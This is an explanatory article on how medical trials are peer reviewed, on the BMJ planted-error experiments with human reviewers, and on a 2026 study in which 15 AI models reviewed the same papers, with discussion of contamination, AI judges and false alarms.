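# AI and human reviewers at finding errors in medical research papers

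## How medical trials are reviewed and what counts as an error

In late October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted an experiment on medRxiv, a website for medical papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The team gave 15 AI models reports of medical trials that contained planted errors. The models found between 53% and 96% of the errors, while human reviewers in an earlier study found 27%, according to *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*, a Polish news report from Geekweek. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what trial reviewers normally do and which errors a reader could find from the paper alone.

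### Randomised controlled trials

A randomised controlled trial is a study that assigns patients to treatments by chance to compare the treatments fairly. An invented trial, also used in the examples below, has 200 patients with high blood pressure. Half get a new tablet and half get a placebo, a tablet that looks the same but contains no drug. After six months the researchers count how many patients in each group have normal blood pressure.

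If doctors chose who got the new tablet, they might pick healthier patients, and the tablet group would do better even if the drug did nothing. Assigning patients at random prevents this. With enough patients, it makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a final difference too large to be luck suggests that the tablet had an effect.

This only works if the researchers protect the comparison from start to finish. Del Mar and Hoffmann (2015), in *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, tell reviewers to check three stages:

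- **Allocation.** It should be random and also concealed, which means that whoever enrols a patient cannot know which group comes next. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the placebo may hold back someone who seems to need the drug.
- **Follow-up.** Few patients should drop out, and the researchers should count every patient in the group to which chance assigned them, including those who stopped taking the tablet. The name for this is an intention-to-treat analysis.
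- **Measurement.** The person who takes the blood pressure should not know who got what, or else the measure should be an objective one.

Del Mar and Hoffmann also advise reviewers to check the trial's protocol (the plan written beforehand) or its entry in a public registry, to see whether the researchers measured an outcome but left it out of the paper.

### Who reviews a trial, and who decides

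The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes rules that many medical journals follow. Its *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* defines peer review as the critical assessment of a manuscript by experts, most of whom do not work for the journal. These experts advise the editor, who can accept or reject a manuscript against their advice. The editor may also reject a sound trial because it does not suit the journal.

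The publisher BMJ, which owns *The BMJ* and many other medical journals, describes the usual sequence in *The peer review process*. An assistant checks that the submission is complete. An editor then rejects papers that fall outside the journal's scope or below its standard and seeks outside reviewers for the rest, at least two for most articles. The reviewers are volunteers and have two weeks to report. After reading their reports, the editor accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for a revision. Some journals add further steps. In an older account of its procedure, *The BMJ* described a weekly committee of two practising clinicians, two editors and a statistician, which discussed papers that had passed outside review. At that time, about half of the original articles never reached an outside reviewer.

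Editors ask reviewers to do more than find errors. BMJ's *How to peer review* first lists questions about what the article adds to existing knowledge, whether it reads well, whether it is original, and whether it is important to doctors and patients. It then lists questions that a search for errors would cover: whether the design can answer the research question, whether the methods are adequately described, whether the results are credible, and whether the conclusions follow from the data. Reviewers should also compare the manuscript with its protocol and completed reporting checklist.

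Reviewers and editors disagree about which of these tasks matter most. Del Mar and Hoffmann cite a survey in which more than 200 reviewers of randomised trials gave the highest rankings to evaluating the risk of bias and checking the conclusions against the results. The 171 editors in the survey ranked both much lower. They mainly wanted to know whether the reviewer recommended publication and whether the topic was important.

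Reviewers work quickly and mostly without training. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* summarises a BMJ study in which reviewers with some training spent an average of 116.9 minutes on a review, and those with none spent 108.5. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites a survey in which 56% of reviewers said there was too little guidance for them, and 68% believed that formal training would be useful. In *Peer review* (2006), Richard Smith, who edited *The BMJ* for 13 years, calls it "vanishingly rare" for a reviewer to ask for the raw data, repeat the analyses and check every reference.

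Many journals ask reviewers to sort the flaws they find into major and minor. Authors must resolve a major flaw before the journal can consider publication, but they may leave a minor one, such as clumsy writing or an unclear table. Del Mar and Hoffmann add the fatal flaw, which no revision can repair, though they concede that people disagree about which flaws are fatal. They advise a reviewer who finds one to describe it, say that the rest of the paper went unreviewed, and stop. This is sensible for a volunteer with two hours to spend, but a reviewer who did it in a test with 14 planted errors might score one out of 14.

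### Four kinds of error

A reader who has only a trial's manuscript can find errors in the text and notice omissions. That reader usually cannot detect fabrication or errors in the data or computer code, because the evidence for them is mostly outside the manuscript.

**Errors visible in the text.** Some errors can be found by reading the paper alone. Suppose the paper on the blood pressure trial states that patients who came on even dates got the tablet and those who came on odd dates got the placebo. That is not random, and anyone who knows the date can tell which group the next patient will join.

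A wrong denominator is just as visible but easier to overlook. Suppose 20 of the 100 patients in the tablet group stopped taking the tablet because of side effects, and the authors leave them out. They report normal blood pressure in 48 of 80 patients on the tablet (60%) and in 50 of 100 on the placebo (50%). But 100 patients were randomly assigned to the tablet, so all 100 belong in the denominator. If 4 of the missing 20 also had normal blood pressure, the correct figure is 52 of 100, and the tablet's advantage falls from ten percentage points to two. The reader cannot work out the 52 from the manuscript, but can see that the tablet group had 100 patients and the result includes only 80.

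The authors might also conclude that the tablet prevents strokes when they measured only blood pressure. Del Mar and Hoffmann count a conclusion that the data do not support as a major flaw.

Some errors are omissions, as when authors write that they "randomised" the patients but do not say how. They may have used a computer-generated list or assigned patients by date. A careful reader can notice the gap but cannot tell which method was used. Del Mar and Hoffmann suggest that missing information may often be a minor flaw, since the authors can supply it in a revision. If the missing item is ethical approval or the trial's registration, they tell the reviewer to pause and have the editorial office ask the authors.

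Omissions are easy to miss because there is no incorrect sentence to notice. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Reporting guidelines such as CONSORT list what a trial report must state, so reviewers can check the paper against them.

Researchers plant errors by rewriting a manuscript, so these errors are normally flaws in the text or omissions. The Russian news report *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) mentions biased allocation to groups and ethical approval among the points that the models in Rust's experiment could flag. A high score in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how well a reviewer finds the other two kinds of error.

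**Errors visible only in the data or code.** If the hospital's file marks the tablet group as 1 and the placebo group as 2, but the statistician's program reads them the other way round, the paper's numbers will all be consistent and the result will be backwards. A reader could not detect this from the paper alone. Less dramatic cases are probably more common, such as code that drops blood pressure readings above some limit as implausible. Loder, Macdonald and colleagues (2024), in *Mandatory data and code sharing for research published by The BMJ*, argue that shared code lets others evaluate such decisions, which affect the results and are hard to describe in a methods section.

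Reviewers have seldom had such material. Smith recalls that *The BMJ* asked for the raw data behind a study "once or twice" and found checking them difficult, expensive and slow. ICMJE notes that some journals have an independent statistician analyse the data before they accept a trial. Since May 2024 *The BMJ* has required trial authors to deposit their data in a public repository and submit their analysis code. *Availability of individual patient data*, a 2026 preprint, found that none of the journal's 32 trials from 2023 had openly available patient data, whereas 19 of the 33 from 2025 did. Another seven from 2025 linked to a repository that yielded no data. In five other major medical journals, the share of trials with open data ranged from 0% to 5.6%. Even *The BMJ* doesn't require the data to be deposited until publication, so a reviewer who reads the manuscript months earlier may not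 have them.

**Fabrication** means inventing some or all of the patients in a trial. Someone who invents a trial can also invent a flawless method of allocation, so the manuscript may look better than an honest one. Smith writes that peer review works on trust and picks up fraud only by chance, and gives the example of Vijay Soman. Soman reviewed a paper for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote a critical report, copied some of the paper's paragraphs and submitted them to another journal as his own work. By coincidence, that journal asked the original author's boss to review the copy, and the original author recognised her own text. It later emerged that Soman had also invented data and patients. The plagiarism led to his exposure, and a reviewer without that connection would have had no reason to investigate.

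Invented numbers sometimes leave traces in a paper's tables. The English anaesthetist John Carlisle screened 5,087 randomised trials from 2000 to 2015 by checking whether the differences between groups at the start of each trial were about as large as chance would produce. Much smaller or larger differences are suspicious. Akst's *More Than 1 Percent of Clinical Trial Reports Appear Flawed* reports that around 80 papers raised concern, and that more than half of those very likely contained errors in key data. Carlisle acknowledged that some of the errors might be honest mistakes. A screen like this can help an editor choose which papers to investigate, but distinguishing fraud from honest mistakes requires the patient records.

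### Detection rate, precision and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer finds errors. The detection rate is the share of the known errors that the reviewer reports:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{known errors that the reviewer reports}}{\text{all known errors}}$$

Precision is the share of the reported errors that are real:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{reported errors that are real}}{\text{all reported errors}}$$

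A reported error that is not an error is a false alarm.

Suppose a paper has 14 known errors. A reviewer makes 20 criticisms, and 10 of them each match a different known error. The detection rate is 10/14, or 71%.

Nobody can compute the precision yet, because ten of the 20 criticisms match nothing on the list of known errors. That list includes only the errors the experimenters planted, and a real trial may have had other flaws before they altered it. If all ten unmatched criticisms are false alarms, precision is 10/20, or 50%. If all ten are correct, it is 20/20, or 100%. If four are correct, it is 14/20, or 70%, and the paper had at least 18 errors, so the 71% describes only the reviewer's success with the planted errors.

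Someone competent has to read the paper and judge each of the ten criticisms. This is slow, and the judges may disagree. Smith quotes two reviewers of the same paper, one of whom found it "extremely muddled" while the other praised its clear style. Some criticisms, such as a request to cite another study, do not allege an error, and the judge has to leave them out of the count.

A detection rate also depends on which errors are in the denominator. If a paper has 9 known major errors and 5 known minor ones, and a reviewer finds 8 of the major errors and 2 of the minor ones, the reviewer's detection rate is 89% for major errors, 40% for minor errors and 71% overall.

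*Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) calls the detection rate "sensitivity" and pairs it with "specificity", which is low when a reviewer demands major changes to papers that had already passed editorial review. Unlike precision, which is measured on single criticisms, this specificity is measured on verdicts about whole papers.

The detection rate alone is easy to inflate. A reviewer who filed 100 criticisms of the paper with 14 known errors might find all 14 and score 100%, but with precision as low as 14%. In that case, the editor or the authors would have to work through the other 86 criticisms.

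## What human reviewers caught in the BMJ experiment

The 27% that news reports gave for human reviewers in 2026 comes from an experiment that *The BMJ* ran more than two decades ago to test whether training improves peer review. Researchers from the journal and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine planted errors in papers and published the results in two articles. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) compared trained reviewers with untrained ones. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) used the same reviews to examine which errors the reviewers had reported.

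### The test papers and the reviewers

The researchers started with three published reports of randomised controlled trials. The trials compared ways of organising clinical work, on subjects such as medical records and communication, so a reviewer from any branch of medicine could follow them. The researchers changed the titles and removed the authors' names and the trial locations. Then they inserted 14 methodological errors into each paper, nine major and five minor.

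They approached reviewers already on the journal's books. Of the 1,256 they assessed, 609 (48%) agreed to take part, though the 2008 paper puts the number randomised at 607. Chance assigned each reviewer to one of three groups:

- The first group attended a full-day workshop on what *BMJ* editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial.
- The second received a self-taught package by post, based on the workshop materials.
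- The third received no training.

Everyone reviewed the first test paper before any training. The second paper went out two to three months after the training, but only to reviewers who had returned the first, and the third went out about six months later to those who had returned the second. Houghton (2022) reports between 418 and 522 reviewers per paper in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing. Since only those who completed one round were sent the next, the 522 must be for the first paper and the 418 for the third.

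Reviewers received the papers much as they would a normal request from *The BMJ*, with the journal's standard guidance and a three-week deadline. They knew that the papers were part of a study and that they would not be paid, but they apparently did not know about the planted errors. Some searched the literature and discovered that the paper derived from a published article. Of these, some assumed that it must be good, while others realised that someone had corrupted it and looked harder.

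Two researchers independently counted the planted major errors that each review caught, without knowing who had written it or which group the reviewer was in. Each review's score was the average of the two counts, which agreed closely, at 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Two editors also rated each review from 1 to 5 with a standard questionnaire covering, for example, how constructive the comments are and whether the reviewer supports them. The editors agreed less closely, at 0.65.

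The experiment counted only planted errors, so it gives a detection rate for these reviewers but not their precision. Nobody knows how many of their other criticisms were false alarms.

### How many errors they found

Before training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. The averages for the second and third papers were slightly higher, but those averages combine trained and untrained reviewers. The table shows the two groups separately where Schroter and colleagues reported them that way.

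| Test paper | All reviewers | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (before training) | 2.58 (29%) | similar | similar | similar |
| Second | 2.71 (30%) | 2.13 (24%) | 2.96 (33%) | 3.14 (35%) |
| Third | 3.0 (33%) | 2.71 (30%) | 3.18 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |

The untrained group did worse on the second paper than reviewers overall had done on the first. Dropout does not explain this, because the reviewers who stopped after the first paper were weaker. They had found 2.11 major errors in it on average, against 2.67 for those who carried on. The errors in the second paper were probably harder to spot, although the reviewers may also have made less effort. Similar reviewers can score 24% on one test paper and about 30% on another, so small differences between detection rates from different papers mean little.

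Reviewers reported even fewer of the minor errors. Houghton gives averages between 0.85 and 1.09 of the five, or 17% to 22%. Some reviewers may have noticed a minor error but thought it wasn't worth mentioning in a paper they wanted to reject. For major and minor errors combined, the averages are between 3.4 and 4.1 of the 14, or about 25% to 30%, a range that includes the 27% quoted in 2026.

Reviewers varied widely around these averages. On the first paper the standard deviation was 1.9 major errors, so a reviewer one standard deviation above the average found about four and a half of the nine, while one equally far below found fewer than one.

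A journal normally asks at least two people to review a trial, and they may catch different errors. If all nine major errors in the first paper had been equally easy to find, each reviewer would have had a 29% chance of reporting any one of them. The share that two reviewers picked at random would find between them is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.29)^2 \approx 0.50$$

or about half. The same sum for the third paper gives 56%. The true figures must be lower, because some errors were easier than others and two reviewers will often report the same easy ones.

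### Which errors they found

Biased randomisation, one of the most serious flaws a randomised trial can have, was the error that reviewers reported most often in all three papers. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it. Among the other reviewers, the figure was below 40% for every paper.

Schroter and colleagues warn editors in particular about errors "concerned with the context of study", which presumably means flaws such as a weak case for doing the trial. A reviewer can spot biased randomisation from a sentence or two in the methods section, but may need to know the earlier research to see that a trial was poorly justified.

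Schroter and colleagues accept that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found a fatal flaw, which could help explain the low scores. The experiment cannot show how much this lowered the average. But stopping early isn't the whole explanation, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they found fewer errors than those who recommended it.

### Verdicts and time spent

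The reviewers were much better at judging whether the papers should be published than at finding their errors. The researchers considered both papers poor enough to reject. For the first paper, 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the study recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who later dropped out. For the second, 76% of untrained reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 84% of those who attended the workshop and 92% of those who used the self-taught package. An editor would usually have received the right advice on whether to publish, even from a reviewer who missed six of the nine major errors.

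These percentages probably overstate the reviewers' skill. All three papers deserved rejection, and the researchers did not include a paper without added errors, so a reviewer who recommended rejection every time would have scored 100%.

The reviews took roughly two hours each. The averages given earlier are for the third paper, and all three groups had spent longer on the first two. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, individual times varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 70 minutes among both trained and untrained reviewers, and the eight-minute gap between their averages could easily be due to chance.

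### The effect of training

Training helped a little at first. Of the nine major errors in the second paper, reviewers who had used the self-taught package found 1.00 more than the untrained group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.37), and those who had attended the full-day workshop with *BMJ* editors found 0.83 more (0.47 to 1.19).

By the third paper the gaps had shrunk to 0.66 and 0.47, and they were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' scores on the first paper and for the number of comparisons. The trained reviewers' scores rose slightly between the second paper and the third, so there was no sign that they had forgotten what they learned, but the untrained group's score rose more. The untrained reviewers may have learned from practice, or the third paper may have been easier.

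The editors' ratings showed a similar pattern. On the second paper, the self-taught group scored 0.29 points higher than the untrained group on the five-point scale, and the workshop group scored 0.16 points higher. Both differences were smaller than the 0.4 points that the team had decided, before the experiment, would be large enough to matter to an editor. On the third paper, the groups' scores did not differ significantly. About four in five reviewers in each trained group had expected the training to improve their reviews.

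Even the short-lived advantage of the self-taught package is somewhat doubtful. Reviewers in that group were less likely to return the second paper, and Schroter and colleagues suggest that those who didn't may not have used the package. If so, the self-taught group was left with its more diligent reviewers, while the untrained group kept a broader mix. The team calculated that the group's advantage in quality ratings would lose statistical significance if the missing reviewers' ratings were 0.46 points lower than the others', which is a large but possible gap.

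Later reviews of the evidence have added little on this point. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, from Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health research, covers ten randomised trials published up to April 2022, but only one supplied evidence on whether training helps reviewers detect errors. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. The figures and the 418 participants match the third paper of the *BMJ* experiment, so this is almost certainly the same result. Cochrane has low confidence in this result.

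The evidence for adding a specialist is slightly better. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools two trials, of 105 manuscripts in total, in which a Spanish medical journal added a statistician to the usual reviewers. The final manuscripts improved by a little over half a standard deviation. Both trials came from one research team at one journal, and they measured the quality of the finished paper, not the number of errors found. Still, years of expertise may help even though a day's instruction does not. The trial results fit with older observational research, cited by Schroter and colleagues, in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews.

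### An earlier experiment with eight errors

In an earlier, similar experiment at *The BMJ*, described in *Effect on the quality of peer review*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. They wanted to know whether reviewers do better when they cannot see who wrote a paper, or when they must sign their comments. Four groups covered the combinations of these two conditions. A fifth group received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know that a study was taking place.

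Of the reviewers, 221 (53%) sent a report. They commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1, and no difference between the groups was statistically significant. Reviewers who could not see the authors' names were no better at finding the weaknesses, but they were less likely to recommend rejection.

The fifth group helps us judge the later experiment, in which all the reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study. Knowing this could have made them careless, because no real decision depended on their work, or more careful, because someone would score it. Godlee and colleagues found no sign of a large effect in either direction, but there were so few errors to find that they could have missed a modest one.

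The two experiments used different papers and different planted errors, but reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the serious flaws in both. The low score is therefore unlikely to be due to one badly chosen paper. Fiona Godlee worked on both experiments, and both used reviewers from a single journal, so they do not show how reviewers elsewhere would have done.

### What the researchers concluded

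Schroter and colleagues wrote in 2004 that their study had confirmed the limitations of peer review, since reviewers had failed to detect major errors in "three straightforward accounts of randomised controlled trials". They did not recommend their own training, and doubted that any simple and cheap course would do much better. They thought something between a one-day workshop and a year of postgraduate study might be feasible, but it would have to cover the wide range of study designs that a medical journal receives.

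The researchers also cautioned that the reviewers who volunteered may not have been typical, that the results might not extend to studies other than randomised trials, and that *The BMJ* would not normally send its reviewers papers this bad. They did not think these problems invalidated the findings. In 2008 they concluded that editors "should not assume that reviewers will detect most major errors".

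## What 15 AI models caught in the same papers

Ruslan Rust's team in the United States, Canada and Singapore gave the *BMJ* test papers to 15 large language models, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Geekweek reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, finding 96% of the planted errors. Гоменюк, who covered the experiment for the Russian science site N + 1, gives a fuller account of the design but puts the top score at 99%.

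### The papers and the reviews

The models reviewed two sets of test papers. The first was the *BMJ* set of three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. According to Гоменюк, the second consisted of randomised trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error. Rust's team added the second set because the models might have memorised the older papers.

A planted error can contradict the rest of the paper. Suppose someone alters the blood pressure paper to say that patients got the tablet on even dates, but the abstract still mentions a computer-generated allocation list. A model could catch the contradiction without recognising that allocation by date is a flaw. So could a human reviewer, but language models are well suited to comparing every sentence of a paper with every other. If a trial's investigators really had allocated patients by date, the paper would probably describe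 the method consistently.

Each model wrote reviews of the papers, and two other AI models compared the reviews with an answer key. Neither news report gives the prompts or says how many reviews each model wrote or how many papers were in the 2026 set.

The results could depend heavily on the prompts. A prompt to review a manuscript for a medical journal leaves open how much of the review should cover errors. A prompt to list every methodological flaw would probably produce a longer list, and one that named the 14 types of error would reveal most of what the model was supposed to find.

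The number of reviews matters because a language model can write a different review each time it receives the same paper. The average score over several reviews shows what an editor could expect from one. Counting every error caught in any of the reviews would give a higher score, just as two human reviewers together catch more errors than one does.

Rust's team must have reached the 96% figure by averaging over several reviews, the two judges or both sets of papers. The three *BMJ* papers contain 42 planted errors, so a model that found 40 of them would score 95%, and one that found 41 would score 98%.

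### Results by model and type of error

The two news reports name only three of the 15 models with their scores. Гоменюк gives 94% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 86% for GPT-6 Luna, both from OpenAI. Neither report has separate results for each type of error or complete results for major and minor errors, but the overall scores limit what those results could be.

Each paper has 14 errors, and 96% of 14 is 13.44. Even if Opus 5.5 found all nine major errors every time, it must also have found an average of 4.44 of the five minor ones:

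$$\frac{14 \times 0.96 - 9}{5} \approx 0.89$$

So it found at least 89% of the minor errors. If it found all five minor errors, the same calculation gives a minimum of 94% for the major ones. The table shows these minimums for each known score, assuming that all the scores cover major and minor errors together.

| Model | All planted errors | Major errors, at least | Minor errors, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
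| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86% | 78% | 61% |
| Weakest model | 53% | 27% | 0% |

The minimums for minor errors stand out because the *BMJ* reviewers reported only about a fifth of those errors. The best models evidently mention small flaws that human reviewers overlook or leave out.

Much less is certain about the weakest model, which may have found most of the major errors and few minor ones, or the reverse. At worst, it found about 2.4 of the nine major errors per paper. Nearly a quarter of the human reviewers did worse, finding one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, a study of AI checks on trial reports.

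A model that always missed one of the 14 types of error and always found the rest would score 93%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored higher, so each found at least one error of every type. GPT-6 Luna's 86% could mean either that it always missed two types or that its misses were spread over many.

### The 99% figure

Гоменюк writes that Opus 5.5 found 99% of the serious errors. Geekweek reports that it found 96% of all the errors, and 99% in the newer papers.

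Either version is mathematically possible. If 99% is the rate for major errors and 96% the rate for all errors, Opus 5.5 found about 91% of the minor ones. If 99% is the rate for the 2026 papers and 96% is an average that weights both sets equally, it found 93% of the errors in the *BMJ* papers. Both would be correct if Opus 5.5 found 99% of the major errors in the newer papers. Rust's team may also have changed the figures between versions, since Geekweek links to the second version of the preprint.

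Neither report contains the numbers needed to settle this. For all planted errors, 96% is the safer figure. Гоменюк also gives a range of 53% to 99% across the 15 models, which probably combines the weakest model's score for all errors with the best model's score for major ones.

### Whether the models had seen the papers before

Contamination is a common objection to tests of medical AI. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a dispute over a *Nature Medicine* paper in which general-purpose models beat specialist medical tools on popular benchmarks. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the losing tools, objected that other models had already been exposed to common benchmark questions. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection is reasonable for any test whose questions have been public for years.

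The same objection applies to the *BMJ* papers. A model trained on the original trial reports might recognise a trial and notice what had changed, as some of the human reviewers did. A model could also have been trained on the 2004 and 2008 articles about the experiment, which discuss the planted errors. If it recognised a test paper, it could look for the kinds of errors they discuss.

A model is less likely to recognize a trial from a 2026 paper, but it still could. A model released in the autumn of 2026 may have been trained on text from earlier that year. Trials also have public records, such as a registry entry or a published protocol, long before their results appear. If the registry entry names blood pressure as the main outcome and the altered paper names something else, a model trained on the entry has a clue that isn't in the manuscript.

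A model that knew the list of errors from the earlier articles could still use it on the newer papers, because they contain the same 14 types of error. This may not be much of an advantage, since any textbook on trials covers errors such as biased randomisation, and a good reviewer would look for them anyway.

The most direct check is to compare each model's scores on the two sets, because a model that relied on memory should do worse on the 2026 papers. If Opus 5.5 found 99% of all the errors in the newer papers, memory of the old ones can't explain its success. If 99% is instead its rate for major errors across both sets, there is no separate score for the newer papers. But if the 96% counts both sets equally, Opus 5.5 must have scored at least 92% on the 2026 papers, even if it scored 100% on the *BMJ* papers.

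A drop in scores between the sets would be harder to interpret, because the newer papers might be more difficult. The human reviewers' scores also varied from one *BMJ* paper to another, and contamination could not explain that variation. Human reviewers would have to read the 2026 papers too to show how difficult they are, and neither news report mentions any who did.

Contamination probably explains little of Opus 5.5's score. Much less can be said about the other models, for which neither report gives separate results.

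### Scoring by AI judges

Гоменюк reports that two Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, compared each review with a fixed answer key. They were blind to which model had written the review. In the *BMJ* experiment, two researchers made this comparison.

The judge has to decide whether the review reported each error on the key. Suppose the key for the blood pressure trial includes "patients allocated by date, so staff could predict the next group". A review that objects to the use of even and odd dates clearly matches. But another might only ask the authors to "describe the randomisation in more detail". A strict judge would count that as a miss because it doesn't identify the method as wrong, while a lenient judge might accept it because it concerns the right part of the paper.

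Leniency would raise all the scores, but it would raise low ones more. Let $d$ be the share of errors that a model really found, and $f$ the share of the missed errors for which the judge wrongly gives credit. If the judge never overlooks a correct answer, the reported score is

$$d + (1 - d) \times f$$

If the judge wrongly gives credit for one in ten missed errors, a reported rate of 53% corresponds to a true rate of about 48%. A reported 96% corresponds to 95.6%, because the best model misses so few errors that the judge has little opportunity to give wrong credit. The judge would have to give credit for 80% of the missed errors to turn a true rate of 80% into a reported 96%. That would require an extremely lenient judge, or a reviewer that wrote something vague about every part of the paper and a judge that accepted it.

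A judge might also favour some models over others. Opus 5.5 comes from the same developer as both judges and is the successor to one of them. The judges were not told who wrote each criticism, but they could have responded to a familiar style. They might also find it easier to match a criticism to the key when its wording resembles their own.

The answer key reduces this risk because the judges only had to decide whether a review named a particular error, not how good the review was. OpenAI's results also suggest that any bias against the stronger models was small. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94% from two Claude judges, so even if all its misses were judging mistakes, they lowered its score by no more than six percentage points. The bias could have been larger for models with lower scores.

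Even a slight bias could determine which model came first, though. The two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol is less than one error out of the 42 in the *BMJ* papers. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that Claude is better than GPT at this task.

A second judge from another developer would have been a better safeguard than a second Claude model. Related models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. It would also help to know whether Fable 5 and Opus 5 were among the 15 models tested, because if so, they scored their own reviews.

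Neither news report mentions a person checking the judges' decisions. Researchers often use AI judges because experts are hard to recruit. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025), for example, used them to decide whether models had found the known problems in withdrawn papers. But one person could have checked all of Rust's results in ten and a half hours, assuming one review per paper and a minute for each of the 630 yes-or-no decisions (15 models times 42 errors). A random sample of 100 would have been enough to reveal a very lenient judge.

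Some evidence from another study suggests that AI judges can agree with people about reviews. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which an AI judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI-written reviews in most cases. However, that is a different task, because an editor can prefer one whole review to another without deciding whether a vague sentence about randomisation counts as a detected error.

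### How much a few papers can show

The 42 errors in the *BMJ* papers are a small sample. If each were an independent test, a score of 96% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 99%. The interval would be 83% to 98% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 73% to 93% for GPT-6 Luna and 38% to 67% for the weakest model.

These intervals overstate the uncertainty about which model is better, because every model reviewed the same papers. Even so, Opus 5.5 found only about four more of the 42 errors than GPT-6 Luna, which could be luck. Suppose Opus 5.5 found four errors that Luna missed, and Luna found none that Opus 5.5 missed. If two equally good models disagreed on four errors, one of them would find all four one time in eight. The gap of about 18 errors between the best and weakest models is far too large to be luck.

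In another way the intervals are too narrow. The 42 errors belong to only 14 types, and a model that spots biased randomisation in one paper will probably spot it in the next. Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent tests the sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of errors, $m$ is the number of errors of each type, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results are within a type, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If we guess that $\rho$ is 0.5, then 42 errors, with three of each type, are equivalent to 21 independent tests. The interval for a score of 96% then widens to about 78–99%.

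If Rust's team had each model review each paper several times, the averages would be steadier, but the reviews would still test only the same 42 errors. The 2026 papers add only new examples of the same 14 types of error. Neither repeated reviews nor the new papers show how well the models would find other types.

Hamroun used a broader sample and got much lower scores. The study planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published in 2026 in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four models, two proprietary and two open-weight, found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. With 200 separate articles, the confidence interval for the best model is about 54% to 67%, so a small sample can't explain why it scored below Opus 5.5's 96%.

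The difference could have several causes. The two studies did not test the same models, and Hamroun chose flaws specific to each article's field, in general science and the life sciences as well as clinical medicine. The 14 errors in the *BMJ* papers are mostly standard faults in one well-understood type of study. A reviewer who notices a few of those 14 also has reason to look for more, while a single flaw in an otherwise sound article gives no such warning. Rust's result is good evidence that the best models can find familiar errors in reports of randomised trials, but it would be a mistake to expect 96% for other studies or subtler flaws.

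### False alarms and flaws in leading journals

Neither news report gives the number of false alarms, and a fixed answer key can't be used to count them. Opus 5.5's score would be the same whether it made 15 criticisms of each paper or 50.

According to Geekweek's summary, the AI also found flaws in papers from respected journals, which suggests that relying on human reviewers alone is becoming dangerous and unethical. The summary doesn't mention how many papers or flaws there were, or whether experts confirmed the flaws. Some of the criticisms may well be right, since good journals publish flawed trials, but a model can also find fault with almost anything.

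In Hamroun's study, the four models also reviewed the 200 articles without planted flaws, and 605 of their 800 reviews (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. The articles had passed editorial review, which doesn't prove that they were sound, but recommendations that differ this much for the same articles can't all be right. A model that recommends major revision or rejection for every paper will flag every flawed one, but its recommendations can't help an editor tell flawed papers from sound ones.

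One way to measure false alarms is to include material without a known flaw. For *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard wrote 20 short extracts from the methods sections of clinical studies, ten with one major flaw each and ten sound. They could then test whether models accept the sound extracts and object to the flawed ones.

Rust's design would allow a similar test with whole papers, because each altered trial has an original. Suppose a model flags biased randomisation in 95% of the altered papers. If it flags the same problem in 5% of the originals, it is responding to the planted error. If it does so in 60% of the originals, it probably makes that criticism of most trials by default, which accounts for much of its detection rate. An expert would still have to check the flagged originals, since some may really have had biased randomisation.

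Гоменюк, a medical journalist, recommends using the models like a spell checker, to flag passages worth checking. Гоменюк adds that an error in a paper does not necessarily mean the study was seriously flawed.

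## How fair the comparison with human reviewers is

The headline of Geekweek's report translates as "AI picks out faults better and faster than people", and an alternative headline asks whether people are still needed. The evidence for "better" is that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the planted errors while the *BMJ* reviewers found 27%. To get from those two numbers to a general claim about AI and scientists, a reader has to accept that:

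1. the two percentages measure the same thing;
2. the reviewers of more than twenty years ago resemble those of today;
3. the models and the reviewers had the same task and tried equally hard;
4. one reviewer is the right thing to compare with one model.

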